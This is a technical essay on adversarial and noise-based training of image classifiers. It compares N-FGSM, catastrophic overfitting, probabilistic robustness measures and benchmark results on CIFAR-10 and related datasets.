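If the noise and the gradient's sign are independent, the N-FGSM histogram is easy to work out. With k = 2ε, a pixel whose sign is positive ends up uniformly distributed on [−ε, 3ε], and one whose sign is negative on [−3ε, ε]. With equally many of each, the two ranges overlap on [−ε, ε], which contains half of all the values. A quarter lie between ε and 3ε, and a quarter between −3ε and −ε. There are no spikes. The mean squared change is

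k²/3 + ε² = (7/3)ε²

so the root-mean-square change is about 1.53ε. De Jorge and colleagues derive the same formula, with independence as an unstated assumption, and report that simulated lengths came very close to it.

The same reasoning gives the histograms of the other one-step methods.

| Training perturbation | Values at ±ε | Values beyond ±ε | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 100% | 0% | 1.00ε |
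| Random-start FGSM, α = 1.25ε | 62.5% | 0% | 0.89ε |
| N-FGSM, clipped to the ball | 50% | 0% | 0.82ε |
| N-FGSM | 0% | 50% | 1.53ε |

Random-start FGSM has the histogram closest to AutoAttack's, in which about 70% of the values lie at ±ε, but it collapses at 10/255. N-FGSM is the most robust one-step method in the table, even though its histogram is very different from AutoAttack's and half its values exceed ε in magnitude. Premise 2, that training perturbations should resemble the attack's, therefore doesn't hold for histograms once the perturbation includes a fresh gradient step.

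De Jorge and colleagues also tested N-FGSM with the clipping restored. Robust accuracy dropped significantly, and the drop grew with the strength of the noise, even though clipping makes the histogram more like an attack's, with half its values at ±ε. However, clipping also removes part of the gradient step, so the ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the histogram's shape. For k = 2ε, half the pixels would end up beyond the bound in the direction of their gradient sign, and clipping them reduces the average movement in that direction from ε to 0.5ε.

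N-FGSM shares one feature with the attack, its use of the sign of the current gradient at each pixel. The gradient step makes up only three sevenths of the perturbation's mean squared length, but in the linear model it accounts for almost all of the rise in loss. For a CIFAR-10 image with normally distributed gradient entries, the step raises the loss by about 38 times the standard deviation of the change in loss caused by the noise.

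### Why strong noise might help

N-FGSM's perturbations are about 50% longer than FGSM's, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a random start helps only by shortening the perturbation. The step from the point where each method computes the gradient is exactly ε per pixel in both, so step length doesn't explain the difference between the methods either.

The noise seems to work mainly by preventing the collapse. At ε = 8/255 with a step of ε, robust accuracy was between 47.9% and 48.2% whether the noise level k was 0.5ε, ε or 2ε. With a step of 1.25ε, robust accuracy was 0.0% at k = 0.5ε, 49.7% at k = ε and 49.8% at k = 2ε. More noise therefore allows a larger gradient step, but improves accuracy little once training is stable.

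Gaussian noise works about as well as uniform noise. De Jorge and colleagues repeated these runs with Gaussian noise of the same standard deviation, and robust accuracy changed by at most 0.22 points in any of nine settings. Both kinds of noise failed in the same setting. The variance of the noise matters more than its shape, as it does when training with noise alone, but this doesn't explain the large difference between uniform and random-sign starts on MNIST.

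De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth. In their plots, the loss around a test image stays nearly linear after N-FGSM or GradAlign training, but not after FGSM or random-start training. One possible explanation is that strong noise discourages filters that amplify noise, like the one in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's small network. A network trained only on images with noise of up to 2ε would probably make many mistakes if it relied on such a filter. Training the same four-filter network with N-FGSM would test this guess and would take little compute.

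### Limits and later work

The default noise isn't always enough. De Jorge and colleagues needed k = 3ε for one SVHN experiment and k = 4ε for a larger network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255. For the larger network on SVHN, reducing the gradient step at the highest values of ε worked better than adding noise.

Robustness can still decline slowly when training avoids a collapse. On a 200-epoch schedule, N-FGSM's robust accuracy peaked at 48.5% and ended at 36.6%, and GradAlign's fell by a similar amount. The problem is called robust overfitting, and PGD training is also known to have it.

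The results on ImageNet conflict. At ε = 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw random-start FGSM collapse after three epochs, while plain FGSM did not. De Jorge and colleagues found the opposite, with robust accuracies of 16.5% for random-start FGSM and 0.1% for plain FGSM. N-FGSM did slightly better, at 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't repeat their ImageNet runs with different random seeds because of the computation required, so chance may explain part of the disagreement.

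Results from 2025 suggest that a moderate amount of unclipped noise may not be enough to prevent collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* combines uniform noise on [−ε, ε] with a penalty on how much the network's outputs change during the attack step. With a gradient step based on a different norm, this method reached 49.6% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, half a point below the best one-step method in the comparison. It collapsed in one of three runs when it used the ordinary FGSM step. The noise was only half as wide as N-FGSM's default, so this failure isn't direct evidence against N-FGSM.

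Work from 2026 still treats the collapse as an open problem for fast training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes N-FGSM as preventing the collapse but warns that many fast methods remain vulnerable. *SORA* (2026) lists random noise as one family of remedies, alongside others like step sizes that adapt during training.

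## When robustness to random perturbations is the goal

The training methods described so far are designed to protect classifiers against an attacker who searches for the most harmful perturbation. Many classifiers only have to handle random perturbations, such as camera sensor noise or an unsophisticated attacker's guesses. Their training noise should resemble the noise they will encounter in use, which may look nothing like attack-derived perturbations.

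### Two definitions of robustness

For an image x with label y and a classifier f, the probabilistic robustness under a distribution q is

PR(x) = P over δ drawn from q [ f(x + δ) = y ]

Worst-case robustness is 1 if f is correct for every δ in the epsilon ball and 0 otherwise. Averaging either quantity over the test images gives a score for the classifier.

The two scores can be far apart. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, tested an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 0.01% under ten-step PGD, but on images it classified correctly when clean, it stayed correct for 97.6% of uniform perturbations of up to 0.03 (about 8/255). The linear model predicts this gap, because noise has only a tiny chance of crossing a margin that an attack crosses easily.

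An average does not show how errors are spread across images. A classifier that fails on 10% of the draws for every image has the same average as one that always fails on 10% of the images and never on the rest. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) therefore also measure the share of images for which PR(x) is at least 1 − ρ, where ρ is a tolerated error rate. At ρ = 1%, the first classifier scores 0% and the second scores 90%.

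Both scores need random sampling, and a small sample misses rare errors. If an image fails on one draw in 1,000, then 100 draws will show no failure about 90% of the time. Special estimators exist for rarer errors. One is multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones.

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls the probabilistic view of robustness more practical than the worst-case view because it quantifies how likely failures are. A safety case for a whole system can use this probability, although it is hard to turn a claim about a network into a claim about the system. Probabilistic robustness is also easier to verify. *PROVEN* (2018) takes methods that certify a network against every perturbation up to some size and adapts them to certify it against noise from a given distribution. This considerably increased the perturbation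 size that could be certified, even when the permitted risk of error was small.

### Uniform noise as the default

Uniform noise is easy to sample and stays inside the same hypercube as the usual attacks. It also makes PR(x) easy to interpret, as the share of the hypercube's volume that the classifier labels correctly.

But there is usually no reason to think that real perturbations are spread evenly over that volume. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, describe the uniform and Gaussian distributions in the literature as merely illustrative. Assessors are supposed to choose and justify a distribution for each application, which they say is often infeasible. Real perturbations can also depend on the image. Noise may be stronger in dark regions, and motion blur depends on how fast an object moves.

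Uniform noise assumes that pixels vary independently, which may be its largest assumption. Suppose a change in exposure brightens a whole CIFAR-10 image by 0.5ε. That perturbation is well inside the hypercube, but the average of 3,072 independent uniform draws has a standard deviation of only about 0.01ε, so tests with uniform noise will in practice never include it.

The flat shape of the uniform distribution matters much less than its width, as it did in training. PRBench tests classifiers with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise at several radii γ. At equal γ the uniform noise was the least harmful, which seems to be purely because its perturbations are smaller. If the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of γ and the Laplace noise a scale of γ, and both were clipped to [−γ, γ], their root-mean-square changes would be 0.72γ and 0.73γ, compared with 0.58γ for uniform noise. Gaussian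 or Laplace noise at γ = 0.08 would then be about as large as uniform noise at γ = 0.1, and the PRBench scores for three differently trained networks closely match this prediction.

| Test noise | Ordinary network | Trained on uniform noise | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, γ = 0.08 | 76.2% | 90.9% | 97.9% |
| Uniform, γ = 0.1 | 61.7% | 82.3% | 96.6% |
| Gaussian, γ = 0.08 | 61.9% | 82.5% | 96.7% |
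| Laplace, γ = 0.08 | 61.0% | 81.9% | 96.6% |

### Penalising the average or the tail

Risk-based training draws perturbations from q and minimises some summary R of the resulting losses:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ R( L(θ, x + δ, y) ), with δ drawn from q ]

If R is the average, this is ordinary training on noise, and one draw per image is enough. Other choices of R depend on how the losses are distributed, so they need several draws per image.

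Robey and colleagues want a classifier that is right for all but a fraction ρ of the perturbations. Their ideal R is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most ρ. At ρ = 0, R is the worst-case loss, ignoring sets of perturbations with zero probability. At ρ = ½, R is the median loss, which equals the average if the loss is linear and the noise is symmetric.

This threshold is hard to optimise, so they replace it with an upper bound, the average of the worst share ρ of the losses. The bound comes from finance, where it is called conditional value at risk (CVaR), and it has a convenient form:

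CVaR = min over α of ( α + E[ max(0, L − α) ] / ρ )

The best α is the threshold u itself, and the second term adds the average excess above it. At ρ = 1 the formula gives the average loss. As ρ approaches zero, it approaches the worst case. The training algorithm repeats these steps for each batch:

1. Draw M perturbations from q for each image and compute their losses.
2. Raise α for an image if more than a share ρ of its losses exceed it, and lower α otherwise.
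3. Repeat the first two steps a fixed number of times, with new draws.
4. Update the network using only the losses above α.

Unlike an attack, the search for α is convex for any network and needs no gradients with respect to the image.

In high dimensions, however, the tail stays close to the average until ρ is extremely small. Suppose the loss is linear and its change under uniform noise has standard deviation s. The worst 10% of draws raise the loss by 1.75s on average, the worst 1% by 2.7s, and the worst billionth by 6.2s. FGSM raises it by about 77s on a CIFAR-10 image with normally distributed gradient entries. No practical number of draws would include an increase close to that size, so training on samples can use only a small part of the objective's range near the average, although in principle the range extends to the worst case.

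A result by Robey and colleagues leads to the same conclusion. They consider two classes of images, each normally distributed around its own centre, and perturbations drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius ε. If the classifier may fail on a share ρ of the perturbations, the best linear classifier is the one that would be best against an attacker with a smaller budget v, where v is the distance from the ball's centre at which a flat cut removes a share ρ of its volume. In 3,072 dimensions with ρ = 1%, v is about 0.04ε, so protecting against 99% of the perturbations reduces accuracy very little. Robey and colleagues prove that this loss of accuracy shrinks like 1/√d in d dimensions for any fixed ρ above zero, but not at ρ = 0. *It begins with a boundary* (2023) studies how this kind of objective interpolates between the two extremes, using a modified version for two-class problems.

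Robey and colleagues tested their algorithm with uniform noise at ε = 8/255. The CIFAR-10 results below include all test images, even those the network misclassifies without noise.

| Training | Clean | Uniform noise, average | Correct for at least 99% of draws | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 79.2% | 1.3% |
| Random noise, average loss | 94.2% | 91.2% | 79.2% | 1.1% |
| Random noise, worst tail | 93.8% | 93.8% | 88.6% | 0.7% |
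| PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 82.3% | 47.1% |

Training on the tail gave the best results against noise but did not help against attacks, which agrees with the linear estimate. Lowering ρ did raise accuracy under attack somewhat, but it also reduced clean accuracy.

The noise-trained baseline's result is suspicious, because training on noise from the test distribution improved nothing. In PRBench, the same kind of training clearly helped and did better than CVaR. It is therefore uncertain whether penalising the tail has any advantage over penalising the average.

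### Noise training or adversarial training

PRBench covers 229 networks, ten architectures and seven image collections. The training methods fall into four groups: ordinary training, six kinds of adversarial training, risk-based training (CVaR and three kinds of noise), and a hybrid called AT-PR. The hybrid runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region in which every point is misclassified. One of the adversarial methods, KL-PGD, is a new variant whose attack maximises the change in the network's predicted probabilities instead of the usual loss.

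The benchmark measures clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks including AutoAttack, robustness to noise, training time, and the gap between training and test performance. The noise scores cover only images the network classifies correctly when clean. The table's last two columns multiply those scores by clean accuracy, which gives roughly the share of all test images the network classifies correctly in noise. The results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under uniform noise.

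| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | γ = 0.03 | γ = 0.12 | All images, γ = 0.03 | All images, γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 93% | 45% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 93% | 66% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | – | 99.4% | 85.3% | 93% | 80% |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 0.0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 89% | 61% |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 86% | 82% |
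| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 84% | 80% |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 87% | 83% |

Training on attack-derived perturbations works clearly better against attacks than training on uniform ones. CVaR had 41.8% accuracy under ten-step PGD but 0.0% under the C&W attack and AutoAttack, so its apparent robustness came from gradient masking.

Whether adversarial training or noise training gives better robustness to random noise depends on whether we count the images that a network misclassifies even without noise. If we count only the images it classifies correctly without noise, adversarial training does better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training provides robustness to noise as a by-product, and they cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods. But networks trained with PGD, an adversarial method, misclassify about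 10 percentage points more of the clean images. When we include those errors, noise training is clearly better at γ = 0.03, and PGD training overtakes uniform-noise training only between γ = 0.08 and γ = 0.1.

Whether misclassified images are counted also explains most of the disagreement between PRBench and Robey and colleagues about PGD training. Robey and colleagues found that a PGD-trained network was correct for at least 99% of draws on 82.3% of all test images. The PRBench figure is 98.0% of correctly classified images, which is 82.2% of all images. PRBench argues that including misclassified images is a mistake because consistently giving the wrong answer is not robustness. However, Robey and colleagues' formula compares each prediction with the true label, so a consistently wrong answer lowers the score. Counting only correctly classified images isolates the effect of noise, but the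 count over all images is more relevant to someone choosing a network for a noisy setting.

Training on attacks computed for the current network improves robustness to uniform noise but reduces accuracy on clean and mildly noisy images. The improvement makes sense because adversarial training penalises large gradients. Training only on stored adversarial examples can instead lower accuracy on corrupted images, as it did in the 2022 contest entry.

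At γ = 0.12 the comparison is also unfair to noise training, because the test noise is about four times as wide as the training noise. A designer who expected such noise would train on it, and the Gaussian row suggests that this would work. If the Gaussian noise was about 24% longer than the uniform noise, as the earlier comparison implies, that modest increase was enough to raise the score from 70.5% to 85.3%, matching PGD training when all images count.

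Noise training was also faster, taking 3 seconds per epoch compared with 30 for PGD, 61 for CVaR and 160 for AT-PR. It generalised better than PGD training. Under uniform noise at γ = 0.03, its score was 4.8 points lower on test images than on training images, compared with 11.4 points lower for PGD.

### When the noise distribution is unknown

Wang and colleagues propose a way to avoid committing to one distribution. They define a set of admissible distributions, all of them inside the epsilon ball, and report the lowest probabilistic robustness that any member of the set produces. They call this non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR):

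NPPR(x) = min over q in the set of P over δ drawn from q [ f(x + δ) = y ]

Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because no single member of the set may reach it. When averaged over images, the value lies between the other two measures:

worst-case robustness ≤ NPPR ≤ PR under any q in the set

If the set contains every distribution, including those that put all their probability on one perturbation, NPPR equals worst-case robustness. Wang and colleagues also prove that distributions allowed to depend on the image give a value at least as low as distributions that are the same for every image.

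The method estimates the minimum by searching over mixtures of Gaussians. A small network can take the image as input and output each component's weight, centre and spread. The method draws low-resolution noise from the mixture, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, and keeps it within the ball. It then adjusts the mixture to reduce the gap between the score of the correct class and the highest wrong score. Random draws from the trained mixture then provide the estimate. Enlarging the noise makes neighbouring pixels vary together, so the method can represent smooth changes that independent uniform noise almost never produces.

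On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the estimates were lower than those under commonly used noise distributions. They are conservative only relative to those distributions, because a search that misses the most harmful distribution gives too high a value, just as a weak attack overestimates robust accuracy.

The set of admissible distributions also needs justifying. If the same distribution must apply to every image but can be arbitrarily narrow, the most harmful one puts all its probability on a single universal perturbation. A set meant to describe a sensor would have to exclude such distributions, which requires knowledge of the sensor.

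### Sampling from an adversarial distribution

Probabilistic Adversarial Training, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, uses samples from an attack to improve robustness to random noise. It draws altered images x′ from

p(x′) ∝ exp( c₂ · L(θ, x′, y) ) · exp( −c₁ · ‖x′ − x‖₂² )

The first factor is larger for images with a high loss, and the second, a Gaussian, is larger for images near the original. The formula resembles the optimal distribution in Adversarial Distributional Training, except that the Gaussian replaces the epsilon ball.

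The theoretical argument starts from a bound on the probability of an error under the Gaussian noise alone. A wrong label means that the correct class has a probability of at most ½, so the cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. It follows that

P(error) ≤ (average loss under the noise) / 0.69

Zhang and colleagues state the bound in a more general form, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. But their proofs show that maximising the bound means minimising the average loss under the Gaussian noise, so the ideal objective is that of ordinary noise training. Attack samples are used only to estimate this average, and each needs a weight proportional to exp(−c₂L) to cancel the attack's bias towards high losses.

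The practical algorithm departs from this ideal. It draws one sample per image and normalises the weights across a batch of different images, so the full weights would almost erase the hard images from training. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues replace c₂ = 0.42 in the weights with β = 0.001. They prove that, with large batches, each update then follows the gradient of

(1/λ) · log E[ exp(λ · L) ], with λ = c₂ − β

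averaged over a reweighted set of images, where E is the average over the Gaussian noise. This is another summary between the average loss, at λ = 0, and the worst case, at large λ.

That proof assumes exact sampling, which the published settings don't provide. The sampler starts from a random image and takes 100 steps, each of which adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and then moves along the gradient. When the loss is flat, each step shrinks the distance to the original image by 18%, so the influence of the random start soon disappears. If the loss is nearly linear, the result is close to x + 0.7∇ₓL, with leftover noise of about 0.0014 per pixel. In effect, the sampler produces an attack whose length grows with the size of the gradient instead of a broad sample of perturbations.

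The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and, in the last column, a larger WRN-50-2 on CIFAR-100. The noise scores again cover only correctly classified images.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Noise, 0.1 | Noise, 0.2 | CIFAR-100, noise, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 49.8% | 16.4% | 6.2% |
| FGSM | 87.2% | 0.0% | 88.9% | 59.9% | 5.3% |
| PGD | 82.0% | 45.8% | 95.3% | 77.0% | 59.0% |
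| PGD with scaling factor | 81.8% | 45.8% | 95.0% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| Probabilistic, without scaling factor | 83.0% | 32.2% | 94.9% | 79.8% | 64.0% |
| Probabilistic, full method | 82.4% | 32.5% | 95.5% | 80.6% | 67.1% |

Under strong noise, the full method scored higher than PGD training by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 on CIFAR-100, but its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 was 13 points lower. A network can also become more robust to noise without becoming robust to PGD. The FGSM-trained network had no robustness to PGD, but it scored 39 points higher than the ordinary network under noise at 0.1.

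Zhang and colleagues say the scaling factor (the weights) keeps the network from concentrating too much on extreme examples. Adding it to PGD training slightly lowered the noise scores for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It raised them for the other three combinations of network and dataset, by 0.6 to 3.2 points at a noise scale of 0.2.

The factor is unlikely to have caused these changes. At β = 0.001, an example with a loss of 5 gets only 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of zero, so training is almost the same as without the factor. Differences between training runs are a more likely explanation. They could also explain the largest change in the ablation, where adding the factor to FGSM training raised the WRN-50-2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD from 0.0% to 42.6%. Catastrophic overfitting seems to have occurred in the run without the factor but not in the run with it.

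The comparison includes no network trained on random noise, although in theory noise training is the direct way to improve the bound. Training with attack samples takes about 7 minutes per epoch on one GPU, mostly because of the 100 sampling steps. A network trained on noise as wide as the test noise would not need those steps, and including it would show whether attack samples help when the classifier only has to withstand random noise.
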